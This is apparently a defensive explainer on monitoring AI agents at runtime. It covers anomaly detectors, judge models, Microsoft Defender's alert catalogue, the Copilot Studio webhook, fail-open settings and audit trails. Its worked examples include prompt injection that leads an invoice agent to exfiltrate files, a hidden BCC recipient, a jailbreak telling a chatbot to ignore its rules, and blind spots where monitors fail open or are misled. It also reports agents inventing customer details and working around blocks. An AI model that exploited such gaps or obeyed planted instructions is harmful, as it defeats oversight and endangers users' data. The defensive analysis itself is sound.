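PrefixGuard, another system that Dubey describes, also scores unfinished runs without calling a language model. It trains on runs labelled by whether they eventually failed, so its users need records of past failures, whereas Dubey's monitor needs only successful runs.

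Simple checks sometimes beat both. On the runs where the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 17 per cent, Dubey also recalculated each agent's stated total from the tool responses it had received. This caught 60 per cent of failures with no false alarms among the 63 healthy runs. Also checking that the agent had made every required call raised the share of failures caught to 96 per cent. For an agent that adds up invoices, it is better to start by recomputing the sum than by modelling normal behaviour.

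### A second model as judge

A language model can also judge whether an action is suspicious. It receives the agent's task, the steps so far and usually a policy, and returns a verdict, often with reasons. Unlike a fixed rule, it can assess whether a search makes sense for an agent processing an invoice. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model uses this kind of evidence.

AgentForesight trains a model that is small by current standards, with seven billion parameters, to audit a run after every step. Dubey cites an F1 score of 66.44 out of 100 for this model on the same outside collection where Dubey's own monitor caught 4.8 per cent of failures. The measures differ because F1 also counts false alarms, but Dubey accepts that the latter monitor, which needs less compute, does not match AgentForesight.

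Designers often overestimate a judge's accuracy. Dubey first assumed that a judge would catch 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flag 2 per cent of healthy cases. When tested on 161 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55 per cent of failures and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of healthy cases. It detected all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18 per cent of those with corrupted tool content. The anomaly monitor caught every case of corrupted tool content in the same data. A current frontier model would probably judge better but cost more.

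The judge also needs a model call for every check. A company can save money by running a cheap monitor all the time and sending only doubtful cases to the judge. In simulations with the measured error rates, this took 6 per cent of the calls needed to judge every step, but found only 43 per cent as many failures. Because the judge reads the same emails and web pages as the agent, an attacker's text may influence both.

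| Method | Compares the action with | Typical misses | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Labelled examples of attacks | New wordings; mistakes by an agent that has read nothing malicious | One pass through a small model |
| Explicit rule | A written policy | Anything nobody wrote down; facts the monitor does not receive | Milliseconds in AgentSpec |
| Anomaly detection | Recorded healthy runs | Slow drift; failures that end quickly; wrong but plausible values | Under a millisecond in Dubey's tests |
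| Judge model | The task and a general sense of what is reasonable | Corrupted data that looks normal; cases where the judge is misled | One language model call |

Some harmful actions would pass all four checks. If a fraudster emails a well-made invoice with false bank details, the email contains no instruction, the agent is allowed to update the supplier's details, the run looks normal and the action fits the task. Detecting the fraud requires outside information, such as the account number the supplier gave last year.

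### Ten malicious calls in a million

Malicious actions are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents make one million tool calls a day, ten of them malicious. Its detector catches 99 per cent of malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It will catch about ten malicious calls and flag about 1,000 harmless ones (999,990 × 0.001), so only about one alert in a hundred will be for a malicious call.

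At ten minutes per alert, checking the day's alerts would take about 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 analysts. Improving detection from 99 to 100 per cent would catch one more malicious call every ten days. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.001 per cent would leave ten false alarms a day, which one person could check in under two hours. The false-positive rate is usually the first thing for a security team to ask a supplier about.

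An inline check with the same error rate would block 1,000 legitimate calls a day. Long tasks are the most likely to be interrupted. If a task takes 100 calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent.

The rates Dubey measured are far higher than 0.1 per cent, though most apply to whole runs. If the million calls came from 10,000 healthy runs, an anomaly monitor that flagged 17 per cent of those runs would raise about 1,700 false alarms a day.

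A second check on the flagged calls can reduce false alarms, but it can also dismiss real attacks. If the company passed its 1,010 alerts to a judge with the rates Dubey measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge's errors were independent of the detector's, about 52 false alarms and five true ones would remain. Analysts could handle that number, but the judge would have discarded nearly half the real attacks.

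It can be better to check fewer actions. Suppose all ten malicious calls are among 10,000 payments and outgoing emails. With the same error rates as before, a detector that checks only those 10,000 actions gives about ten false alarms and ten true ones. It misses any attack that uses another tool, so this works only if the company knows which tools can do serious harm. Blocking is easiest to justify for a few dangerous actions under precise rules, where somebody can find and correct the cause of a wrongful block. Weaker statistical signals are more useful as alerts, especially when software groups the alerts from one session into a single incident.

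### Safe steps and unsafe tasks

Even a correct block may cause problems for the task. The invoice agent might update a supplier's record and then have its confirmation email blocked, leaving the supplier unaware of the change. The agent may also attempt the blocked action in a different way.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two small open models on simulated airline and retail customer service. In the basic setup, the agent's tool calls ran immediately. In the other two, a planner chose the next step, an actor proposed a tool call and a verifier could reject it, with the same language model in all three roles. In one of these two setups, the verifier also received the company's explicit policy. If the verifier rejected three attempts, the program let the third through anyway. Across 2,970 runs, a task counted as a safe success only if the agent reached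 the right result without any violations.

For one model in the retail tasks, the verifiers intercepted 94.1 per cent of the calls that broke policy, but the model completed at most 0.6 per cent of the tasks safely. Across both models and both domains, agents with a verifier safely completed between 0 and 5.3 per cent of tasks. After a verifier rejected a call, the agents seldom found an acceptable way to continue. Many violations involved invented customer details. In one run, the user declined to identify themselves, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted these details.

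Dantas and colleagues conclude that intercepting unsafe actions does not ensure safe completion, because a blocked agent looks for another unsafe path. Arithmetic alone supports the claim that interception is not enough. If a monitor stops 94 per cent of bad calls and an agent proposes ten, at least one gets through about 46 per cent of the time, assuming independent errors. The explanation that blocked agents look for another unsafe path goes further than the evidence, since safe success was already between 0 and 2.6 per cent without any verifier, and the John Doe run had no verifier to evade. The study mainly shows that verification did not correct agents that were already breaking the rules.

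Kamath and colleagues' results on the same benchmark suite are much more encouraging. GPT-5 completed 66.1 per cent of tasks within the rules without a guard and 70.6 per cent with Agent-C. The gap between the two studies has several possible causes, since Kamath and colleagues used stronger models and the studies did not test for the same violations. Unlike the verifiers, Agent-C also checks identities against the shop's records and steers the model towards a permitted call as it generates the call. Sah and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard, a program that rejects any customer or order number that did not appear in an earlier tool response. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest grade of certainty to the claim about the verifier tax because it rests on one study.

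The "tax" in the name is the extra computing. Verification multiplied the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, by 2.0 to 2.8. Less is known about how much delay monitoring adds. Dantas and colleagues compared six enforcement systems and found a figure in milliseconds only for AgentSpec, although Wang and Wei do report that ProbGuard takes under 50 milliseconds in household tasks and about 100 in driving. Ferrando timed a guarded tool call at 0.3 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.2 with eight, but those monitors did no analysis. None of the 38 studies in the survey measured how much longer a whole task took.

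## What does Microsoft Defender raise alerts about?

Microsoft Defender combines several of these methods. It uses a text classifier to detect prompt injection, Microsoft's own data on malicious sites and addresses to identify dangerous links and connections, and anomaly detection to flag unusual use. Defender is a family of security products, and Microsoft has added AI to it in stages. The alerts a company gets depend on which of these products it has, where it built its agents and, since July 2026, which licence it pays for.

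### Five kinds of protection under one name

Defender for Cloud protects services that a company runs in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Its AI services plan covers AI models there and the applications that use them. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (Hadidi, 2025) described the plan as generally available, meaning a finished product. Microsoft added protection for agents later, initially as previews, which customers can use but Microsoft may still change substantially. Microsoft started with Copilot Studio agents in September 2025 and added jailbreak alerts for them that November.

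The agent products now depend on Agent 365, a register and control panel for a company's agents. Microsoft released it on 1 May at $15 per user per month (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it by November.

| What Defender protects | Preview | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in Azure (AI services plan) | By March 2025 | Generally available; no longer covers agents |
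| Copilot Studio agents | September 2025 | Threat detection needs an Agent 365 licence |
| Foundry agents | February 2026 | Threat detection needs an Agent 365 licence |
| Agents registered in Agent 365 | April 2026 | Generally available since July, though the alerts may still be in preview |
| Local agents on Windows computers | June 2026 | Still in preview over the summer; Microsoft announced an extension in November |

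The July entries in Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's own notes, conflict on whether threat detection for Agent 365 agents is still in preview. One entry lists the whole security package, including threat detection, as generally available, while another lists threat detection for these agents as a preview. Customers should probably treat the alerts as unfinished.

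On 1 July 2026 Microsoft removed the agent alerts from the older products. It replaced them with what it calls equivalent alerts, which use the logs that Agent 365 collects. A company without the new licence still gets alerts about its models but has lost threat detection for its Copilot Studio and Foundry agents.

Registering an agent is not always enough to get alerts about it. An April release note, which Devicebase reposted as *(Preview) Microsoft Defender now integrates with Microsoft Agent 365* (2026), explains that Defender can detect threats to agents that include Microsoft's software kit, but can block tool calls only if they pass through Microsoft's gateway. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes a preview that adds agents built on Amazon, Google and Anthropic platforms to Defender's inventory. That preview assesses each agent's setup, which is different from monitoring what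 it does.

Alerts can also go missing when Defender isn't connected to Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *Real-time agent protection during runtime* explains that Defender still blocks suspicious actions by Copilot Studio agents in this case, but the alerts and incidents don't appear in the Defender portal. A security team could easily conclude that there had been no suspicious activity.

### The alert catalogue

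Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* is the most detailed list. In February 2026 it contained 29 alerts, 17 for AI applications and 12 for agents built in Foundry. The agent alerts were all in preview.

Each alert has a severity of low, medium or high, which helps analysts decide what to investigate first. It also lists one or more tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A tactic is the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting into a system (initial access), avoiding security controls (defence evasion) or taking data out (exfiltration). Microsoft includes the tactics because knowing an attack's purpose makes it easier to investigate and report.

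| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Severity | Main tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempt, blocked or only detected | 4 | Medium | Privilege escalation, defence evasion |
| Instructions in invisible characters | 2 | High | Impact |
| Malicious link in a prompt, tool response or answer | 6 | High | Collection or impact |
| Probing, or attempts to extract the system's instructions | 3 | Low | Reconnaissance or impact |
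| Suspicious network address or client program | 6 | High for addresses, medium for programs | Execution |
| Unusual access or administrative operation | 2 | Medium | Initial access |
| Unusual volume or repetition of requests | 3 | Medium | Impact |
| Credentials or unusual sensitive data in answers | 2 | Medium | Credential access or collection |
| Unusual tool call | 1 | Low | Execution |

The labels sometimes fit the alerts poorly. The alert for a connection through Tor, a network that hides where its users are, is labelled with the tactic "execution". In ATT&CK this means running malicious code, but a person can connect through Tor without running any. Hadidi lists the alert for invisible characters as medium severity, while the catalogue lists it as high. Hadidi's entry lists the same three tactics as the entry just before it, so the difference may be a copying mistake. A team that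 sorts alerts automatically by these labels should check them on real alerts first.

**Jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a direct prompt injection in which a user tries to get the model to break its rules. Defender relies on Prompt Shields, Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection, to detect these attempts. Prompt Shields can block an attempt or only detect it, and Defender has a separate alert for each outcome. An attempt is only detected when the company's filter settings allow the text through or the classifier's confidence is too low to block it. Microsoft rates both alerts medium severity, but analysts should usually investigate unblocked attempts first because the text may have reached the model.

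**Invisible characters.** In ASCII smuggling, an attacker writes instructions in characters that a screen doesn't display but a model can read. According to Hadidi, the hidden text may come from a hostile user, an innocent user who pasted it from elsewhere, or a document store connected to the application. So the analyst can't assume that the user named in the alert is the attacker. Hadidi recommends removing such characters before the text reaches the model, which is much easier than filtering out malicious requests in ordinary language.

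Defender has six alerts for malicious links, which it detects by comparing links with Microsoft's threat intelligence, its data on known attackers and malicious sites. All six have high severity, but their meaning depends on where the link appears. A link in a user's prompt may be an attempt to plant it where other users will find it, while a link in an answer suggests that something is wrong with the application itself. Hadidi lists poisoned training data, altered instructions and an earlier attack on the application's documents among the possible causes. Defender may miss a new phishing site until Microsoft learns about it.

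**Suspicious access.** Six alerts concern connections from Tor, from addresses involved in other attacks, or from suspicious client programs. A client program identifies itself with a short text called a user agent, a term unrelated to AI agents. According to the catalogue, a suspicious user agent means that the company's resources "were likely compromised". Hadidi more cautiously says it may only mean that somebody is attempting an attack, which seems the better reading because an attacker's program can send a request without succeeding. Even valid requests can trigger a separate alert for unusual access, for example if a developer moves an application to a new network.

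In a **wallet attack**, an attacker sends a flood of requests to run up the victim's bill. Defender detects large numbers of identical requests, or volumes that are unusual compared with past use. Defender's AI services plan costs $0.0008 per 1,000 tokens, according to Villarreal (2026) in *Extending Defender's AI Threat Protection to Microsoft Foundry Agents*, so a billion extra tokens would presumably add $800 to the Defender bill, on top of the cost of the model itself.

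**Secrets in answers.** One alert reports passwords or other credentials in a model's answer. Hadidi attributes such leaks to training data that contained credentials, or to a prompt that made the system fetch them from its tools or memory. Another alert, still in preview, reports kinds of sensitive data that the application has not included in its answers before. It needs past answers to compare against, so it doesn't work for a while on a new application.

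### Only one alert about an action

Twelve of the 29 alerts concern text or links sent to the model, and 11 concern who is connecting or how heavily they use the service. Four concern the model's answers, and one concerns a link of unclear origin. The remaining alert, "anomalous tool invocation", reports that an application tried to call a tool in an unexpected way. Microsoft rates it low severity and lists it under applications. None of the 12 alerts it lists for agents concerns a tool call the agent chose to make.

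The low rating is defensible because many unusual tool calls are harmless, and a high rating would send analysts after many false alarms. But a harmful action by an agent may show up only as an unusual tool call, and analysts who start with the high-severity alerts will reach it last.

Suppose the company had built its invoice agent in Foundry, and an attacker emailed it the hidden request for sensitive files. If the request was written in invisible characters, Defender should have raised a high-severity alert. If it was written in ordinary words in white text, the catalogue had no obvious alert for it, because Microsoft describes the jailbreak alerts as covering direct injection. The catalogue also had no alert for the agent's search for the files or its email to the attacker.

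Microsoft advertised broader coverage than these alerts provide. When the Foundry preview opened on 2 February 2026, Villarreal listed seven risks that it covered. Some correspond to alerts in the catalogue. "Resource overload" matches the wallet alert, and "human manipulation" roughly matches the alert for malicious links in answers. But no agent alert directly detects tool misuse, goal manipulation or deceptive behaviour, which were also on the list. Defender might detect a jailbreak that leads to one of these, but an agent can misuse a tool without being jailbroken, as happened when the assistant removed a gym customer from a waiting list.

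Newer detections focus more on what agents do. *Copilot Defender Threat Protection* (Verboon, May 2026) provides a search for blocked agent activity, including unsafe tool calls, suspicious access to an agent's knowledge sources and leaked secrets. *Runtime Protection for Agents* (Trent) describes checks for agents that put secrets in a tool call, spread malicious content or send data to untrusted destinations. The last check might catch the invoice agent's email if Defender considered the attacker's domain risky. The July release notes that Releasebot copied describe alerts based on how agents use tools as well as what users type.

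However, some of these detections no longer raise alerts by default. Since 1 July, Microsoft has recorded the results of Agent 365's real-time rules as "behaviors", entries in a table that analysts can search. Trent explains this applies to actions Defender blocks and to those it only records. A team that wants an alert has to write its own detection rule for the table. Alerts from the slower analysis of logs continue, as does the older real-time protection for Copilot Studio agents at companies that still use it.

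This should reduce the number of minor alerts. But if nobody writes a rule or searches the table, Defender could block the same agent ten times in a night without the security team noticing. A preview that began on 17 November helps teams that do write rules by combining related alerts from one rule into a single incident.

Defender monitors local agents differently, by checking the user's prompt, each proposed tool call and each tool response for prompt injection. In June 2026 it could do this for two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Microsoft gives the example of a web page containing hidden instructions for a coding agent to send a file of secrets to an outside address. Whether Defender blocks the action or only records it, the security team gets an alert called "Suspicious AI prompt injection". This alert covers the indirect attacks missing from the Foundry list. Like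 other injection detectors, these checks would miss an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake.

Microsoft's latest addition, a November preview, covers device code phishing against users of GitHub Copilot CLI. The attacker starts a sign-in, tricks a developer into approving it, and can then act with the developer's rights.

### From a suspicious prompt to an incident

Suppose a company runs a support chatbot on a model in Azure. A stranger connects through Tor and tells the chatbot to ignore its rules and list other customers' orders. Prompt Shields classifies the message as a jailbreak attempt, but the company's filter settings allow it through. Defender raises a medium-severity alert based on that classification. It raises a separate, high-severity alert because threat intelligence identifies the Tor address. The two alerts may arrive at different times because some kinds of analysis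 take longer than others.

The company can choose whether its alerts include the suspicious part of the user's prompt or the model's answer. Appel examined one of these alerts in *AI workload threat protection in Microsoft Defender for Cloud* and found the suspicious segment and the name of the model, but not the full history of prompts. Leaving out the rest of the conversation gives users some privacy, but an analyst may be unable to tell from the alert whether earlier messages led up to the request or whether the chatbot complied, and then has to check the logs.

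Defender XDR joins both alerts into one incident, and the alerts can also go to Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM. The incident might include other events involving the same account or address, such as a failed sign-in to the company's network. A diagram links the accounts, devices and services involved. Microsoft says the diagram helps analysts judge how far the damage could spread, which it calls the "blast radius".

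Combining alerts is most useful when each one alone is weak evidence of an attack. For the invoice agent, a suspicious email, a hidden instruction and an unusual file search might each have an innocent explanation. If all three involve the same mailbox within a minute, an attack is much more likely.

The analyst then has to decide whether the incident is real and how urgent it is. In the chatbot's case, the analyst would first check its answer, because Prompt Shields did not block the request. If the chatbot refused, the analyst may only need to block the address, but if it listed the orders, the company has a data breach. When an alert about hidden characters names a known user, Hadidi advises checking that person's access rights and whether somebody has compromised their device or account.

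Microsoft runs a workshop where security teams can practise responding to alerts. Participants set off a jailbreak alert, a phishing link alert and a suspicious user agent alert in a test system. They examine each alert's evidence, severity and identifiers, then improve the system's defences and test it again.

AI agents can now do part of the triage. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026) reports that Microsoft has made two such agents generally available, one to assess incoming alerts and one to investigate incidents. Security teams must approve any high-impact action. A triage agent reads attackers' text as evidence, so its own actions need monitoring.

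### What Microsoft publishes about accuracy

Microsoft's catalogue gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for any of the 29 alerts. Villarreal calls the threats that the Foundry preview covers "high-signal" but offers no measurements. Microsoft describes the added delay for local agents as minimal but gives no figure. It recommends that companies start in audit mode, where Defender raises alerts without blocking anything, and use this period to check how accurate the detections are.

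This leaves most of the measuring to customers. Appel points to a dashboard that shows how many prompts Defender has scanned and how many alerts it has raised. Once its analysts identify which alerts were false, a customer can calculate its own false-positive rate.

A small trial can't show that the false-alarm rate is low enough. If a company tests n harmless actions and gets no false alarms, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. It would need about 3,000 harmless actions without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

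Missed attacks are harder to measure because they don't appear in the alerts. A company has to plant test attacks and count how many Defender detects. Microsoft supplies a notebook, a ready-made set of small programs, that safely triggers chosen alerts and is a good way to confirm that they reach the security team. But Microsoft designed these tests to trigger known alerts, so passing them is weak evidence that Defender would detect attacks with new wording.

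For that, the company needs test attacks from somebody who did not build the detector. Even if Defender caught all 30 attacks in such a test, by the same calculation it could still miss up to about 10 per cent of attacks. The test should also use the kinds of file that the company's agents receive. In the March 2025 preview of the AI services plan, Microsoft scanned only text, so Defender would not have checked an instruction inside a photograph of an invoice.

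## How does a check stop an action before it happens?

Besides raising alerts, Microsoft Defender can block some actions with an inline check. Microsoft has published the interface that Copilot Studio uses for such checks, so readers can follow a single check from the agent's request to the answer.

The interface is a webhook, a web address that a program calls automatically when a certain event occurs. When the orchestrator chooses a tool, it sends the details to this address and waits for a response. The service that responds can be Defender, another company's product or a program the customer wrote. Microsoft limits the webhook to agents with generative orchestration, where the model picks the steps. Classic agents, which follow conversation paths a person laid out in advance, run without this check.

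### One email, field by field

In Microsoft's example for developers, a user has asked an agent to email a customer. Before the agent sends the email, the service receives this:

| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| User's message | "Send an email to the customer" |
| Recent history | The agent asks which customer, and the user answers John Doe |
| Planner's stated reason | "User wants to notify customer" |
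| Earlier tool outputs | A lookup tool returned the customer's email address |
| Tool definition | "Send email", with a description and two inputs, "to" and "bcc" |
| Proposed inputs | The customer's address in "to", and a different address in "bcc" |
| Metadata | Identifiers for the agent, user, trigger, conversation and step |

BCC stands for blind carbon copy, so the customer would not know that the other recipient, whom Microsoft named "hacker", had also received the email. The first address follows from the request, because the user named John Doe and the lookup tool returned his address, but the second appears nowhere in the user's messages or the earlier outputs.

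A simple rule could catch this by requiring every recipient's address to appear earlier in the request. But the email would still pass if an attacker had planted the address in a document that the agent read, because the address would then be among the earlier outputs. A better rule would accept addresses only from the customer database. The service can apply this rule because each earlier output comes with the name of the tool that produced it.

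The service must return one value, true to block the call or false to allow it. It can also return a numeric code, a plain-language reason and debugging details. In the example, it blocks the call and returns code 112, a reason stating that the BCC field contains a noncompliant address, and details identifying the field and address. Microsoft doesn't specify the rule behind this decision.

The user's message is a mandatory field, but the stated reason, history and earlier outputs are optional, so developers can't count on getting them. The stated reason is also weak evidence because it comes from the model, which an attacker may have misled.

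If the service allows the call, the agent continues and the user notices nothing. Microsoft's guide for developers says the agent skips a blocked tool, but its guide for administrators says the agent stops processing immediately and notifies the user. A company should test what happens after a block on a task with several steps, because an invoice agent that stops halfway may already have changed a record.

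### The one-second limit

The service has less than 1,000 milliseconds to answer. According to the developers' guide, the agent treats a missing answer as "allow" and runs the tool. This is the default setting in the administrators' guide, and an administrator can choose "Block the query" instead, for errors as well as late answers. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the manual for a rival security company's checking service, confirms that the administrator's setting applies.

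The time limit also includes the network round trip, so explicit rules and small classifiers suit it better than a second language model. Under the default setting, a judge model that took two seconds to answer would never block anything, however accurate it was.

For a plan of twelve tool calls made in sequence, the checks can add at most about 12 seconds, or one second per call. If each answer took a tenth of a second, they would add 1.2 seconds. A 12-second delay matters little for an invoice agent working through a mailbox, but a customer waiting in a chat would notice it. The longest delay is most likely when the service is down. Under the default setting, each plan would then take up to 12 seconds longer, with none of its calls checked. With blocking switched on, the first missing answer would end the plan.

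### Failing open and failing closed

A check fails open if the action goes ahead when the check returns no result, and fails closed if the action stops. The main argument for failing open is availability. A checking service that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it fails closed, every agent that depends on it stops for those 43 minutes, even though nothing is wrong with the agents.

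Occasional late answers also interrupt plans. If one answer in a thousand is late, and the delays are independent, 1.2 per cent of twelve-call plans will stop partway (1 − 0.999^12). If one in a hundred is late, 11.4 per cent will. Stopping can be more dangerous than acting without a check. An agent that restores servers after a network failure might lose contact with its checking service in the same failure, and would then stop while the servers were still down.

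The argument for failing closed depends on why the answer is missing. In the earlier example, a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, ten of them malicious. If one answer in a thousand is late at random, failing open lets a malicious call through unchecked about once every 100 days (10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a day), while failing closed stops about 1,000 legitimate calls every day. If late answers are unrelated to attacks, failing open looks much better. But if an attack coincides with an outage, or the attacker caused the outage, failing open lets all the malicious calls through.

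The right choice therefore depends mostly on how much harm one unchecked action can do and whether anyone can reverse it.

| Action | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search a public help page | Open | Little can go wrong |
| Draft a reply for an employee to send | Open | A person reads it first |
| Update a record that has saved versions | Usually open | Staff can restore the old version |
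| Email a file outside the company | Closed | Nobody can recall it |
| Pay an invoice or change bank details | Closed | The money may be gone |
| Delete data or grant access | Closed | The damage can spread before anyone notices |

In Copilot Studio, an administrator chooses whether to fail open or closed for a whole environment (a container for a group of agents and their data), not for each action. A company could put its payment agents in an environment that fails closed and its question-answering agents in one that fails open. But the invoice agent would still have one setting for both searching the finance policy and changing bank details.

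Some products, such as the one described in Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026), can allow an action, block it or hold it until a user approves it. A similar system could hold a payment for a person to review whenever the automatic check returned no result. Somebody has to be available to do this, so an agent that processes invoices overnight might have to wait until morning.

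### What the webhook can't check or change

The webhook runs before the tool does, so it can't check the tool's output. If the agent asks to open a web page that contains hidden instructions, the service may reasonably allow it, and the page's text then goes to the model. Copilot Studio can include that text in its next request to the service, which may then block whatever the instructions led the agent to attempt. If the agent answers the user without trying to use another tool, there is no next request, and the service never receives the text. Copilot Studio also has built-in protection against prompt injection.

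The service also has to allow or block the whole call, so it can't remove the BCC address and let the rest of the email through. CrowdStrike's product can normally edit data, for example to hide a sensitive value, but with Copilot Studio an editing rule only reports the problem and lets the call through unchanged. A customer who assumed the rule still hid the value would send it out in full.

The quality of the check depends on how much of the request the service uses. CrowdStrike's product receives all the fields but analyses only the tool's name and inputs. In the BCC example, it could recognise a forbidden address but couldn't detect that nobody had mentioned the address before. Companies that use the same webhook with different services may therefore get quite different protection.

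A company that uses an outside service to prevent leaks also takes on a privacy risk, because it has to trust that service with its agents' conversations. Microsoft warns that an outside provider may process or store the data in another region under its own policies. CrowdStrike's product logs the latest message, the conversation history and the tool's inputs, though customers can restrict the log to metadata.

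### Microsoft's three scenarios

Microsoft illustrates how Defender works with the webhook in three scenarios. In the invoice scenario, Defender receives the proposed search and its query, along with the earlier outputs and details of the email. It blocks the search, so the agent never reads the files.

In the shared-document scenario, a malicious employee adds instructions to a SharePoint document they are allowed to edit. An agent that summarises documents follows the instructions and opens a file of transactions that the agent is allowed to read but the employee is not. The agent then tries to email the contents to the attacker's domain, but Defender blocks the email. The agent has already read the file by then, so this attack gets a step further than the one on the invoice agent.

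In the reconnaissance scenario, anyone can use a support chatbot without signing in. An attacker asks it a series of questions to find out which tools and information sources it has, hoping to extract customer data later. Defender detects the probing and blocks the resulting tool calls.

These examples illustrate what the design can do, and Microsoft doesn't present them as measurements. Microsoft based them on attack techniques it had observed or considered likely. It doesn't report how many attempts Defender blocked or missed, or how many ordinary requests Defender stopped by mistake.

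### Hooks on a developer's computer

For coding agents that run on a developer's own computer, Defender uses hooks at the prompt, the tool call and the response instead of Copilot Studio's webhook. Microsoft says Defender can detect a hidden instruction in the response before the agent acts on it, which covers the gap in the webhook.

An administrator chooses one of three modes. Block mode stops the action and notifies the user, audit mode only raises an alert, and disabled mode turns the inspection off.

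In *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, Pisinger examined the hooks that Defender had installed on a computer with GitHub Copilot CLI. They run at Microsoft's three points, and also when a session starts and when the agent stops. Each hook finds where Defender is installed and runs a scanning program, with a 12-second limit.

The theoretical maximum delay is therefore much longer than the webhook's. A session with one prompt and twelve tool calls would run 27 hooks, two for each call and three others, which could take up to 324 seconds in total. Actual scans should be much quicker, and a longer limit makes a slow one less likely to end without an answer. The command on Pisinger's computer does nothing if it can't find the scanning program, so a damaged installation would probably leave the agent running unchecked. Pisinger didn't test any attacks.

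Defender can find more kinds of local agent than it can protect. When Microsoft introduced the feature in June 2026, Defender could discover more than 20 kinds on Windows and Mac computers but block actions by only two (Shteinberg, 2026, *The next frontier in endpoint security*). Microsoft later extended the protection to OpenAI's Codex CLI and the GitHub Copilot app, and made it generally available on Windows in November (Microsoft, *defender news*). An agent on a Mac may therefore appear in a company's inventory without this protection.

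For some agents that lack suitable hooks, such as OpenClaw and the chat mode of ChatGPT Desktop, Defender inspects the network traffic between the agent and its model. Appel notes that this doesn't work if the agent uses HTTP/3 (a newer web protocol) or certificate pinning (accepting only particular security certificates). Microsoft's ready-made policy for managing many computers turns on only the hooks, so an administrator has to enable network inspection with a separate script.

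### The Agent 365 tooling gateway

Microsoft's third design puts the check in a gateway between agents and their tools. Trent explains that it covers Work IQ (Microsoft's set of MCP servers for data such as mail and files in Microsoft 365) and other MCP servers that a company has registered with Agent 365. Defender checks both calls and responses. Developers don't have to add a check to each tool.

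A default rule audits suspicious activity across all agents and blocks nothing. To block actions, an administrator writes custom rules, which can apply to all agents or only some. Each rule lists the threats it covers. A company could block leaked secrets everywhere but only audit unusual destinations for its sales agents, because they write to new customers every day.

These rules also failed open when Microsoft moved them to a new settings page on 1 July 2026. Microsoft warned that existing blocking rules would stop working that day until administrators recreated them. A company that missed the notice would have lost its blocking while its agents kept running. A company can catch this sort of failure by making a harmless but forbidden test call every day and confirming that the gateway blocks it.

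The same notice is unclear about whether real-time protection for Copilot Studio agents requires an Agent 365 licence. It lists the protection among the features that require one, but also describes the existing protection as unchanged for customers who continue to use it. Miller (2026), an analyst who specialises in Microsoft's security products, concludes that customers now need Agent 365 to get comparable features. Probably the webhook stayed the same and the licence for using Defender with it changed.

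| Design | What it covers | When it checks | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio webhook | Tools of Copilot Studio agents with generative orchestration | Before each tool call | Allow or block |
| Defender's local hooks | Supported agents on Windows computers | At the prompt, before a tool call and after the response | Audit or block |
| Agent 365 tooling gateway | Work IQ and other registered MCP servers | At the tool call and the response | Audit by default, or block under a custom rule |

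### Why companies start in audit mode

Microsoft's advice to start the local hooks in audit mode makes sense because a false alarm there takes an analyst a few minutes, while in block mode it interrupts a developer's work. Microsoft suggests that a company start with a few computers and review the alerts for one to two weeks. The company reports any false alarms to Microsoft, extends audit mode to more computers, and switches groups to block mode once the alerts are accurate.

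Suppose 20 developers take part and each developer's agents make 200 tool calls a day. Over ten working days, they would make 40,000 calls. If Defender wrongly flagged one call in a thousand, the team would find about 40 false alarms, enough to identify common causes such as a test file full of sample attacks. The team would still have to plant attacks to learn about the ones Defender misses.

In audit mode, Defender doesn't block the attacks it detects. Microsoft also gives every audit alert its lowest severity, "informational", so that analysts don't treat it as an active threat. The team running the trial has to read those alerts promptly, or it may learn of a real theft days later.

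A company can block some actions and only record others. For the gateway, Trent recommends leaving the default audit rule on and adding narrow blocking rules for threats that Defender can identify with high confidence. The webhook has no audit setting, but a service can return "allow" every time and record what it would have blocked. CrowdStrike's product has a log-only option that records activity without applying detection rules, so it helps a company learn what agents do but doesn't test the rules.

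Before relying on a trial that produced no alerts, the company should also confirm that the check is running. Microsoft provides a harmless test prompt that should trigger an alert from the local hooks. One reader of Appel's guide reported turning everything on and getting no alert from the test prompt.

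## How is a record of every agent action produced?

The company needs a record of every tool call, whether a check allowed it, blocked it or never ran, so that it can work out later what happened. Each entry in this audit trail describes one step, and the company has to decide what an entry should contain before anything goes wrong. For an agent, an entry also needs to include what the agent had read, because a sentence in an email can lead it to make a payment.

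### One entry for the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice agent receives a supplier's email and makes a tool call to update the supplier's record. The middle column below shows a full entry for that call. The right-hand column compares it with Agent 365's format, which Microsoft documents field by field. "Searchable" means that analysts can query the field in Defender.

| Item | Example entry | In Agent 365's format |
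|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026, 09:14:07.22 to 09:14:07.41 UTC | Required, searchable |
| Agent identity | Invoice agent, with its own identifier | Required, searchable |
| Agent version | 14 | No field |
| On whose behalf | Finance department; no signed-in user | User's identifier required once per run, searchable |
| Tool | "Update record" in the customer database | Required, searchable |
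| Inputs | Supplier 2071, €3,200, bank account ending 4417 | Required, not searchable |
| Result | Success; version 8 of the record replaced version 7 | Required, not searchable |
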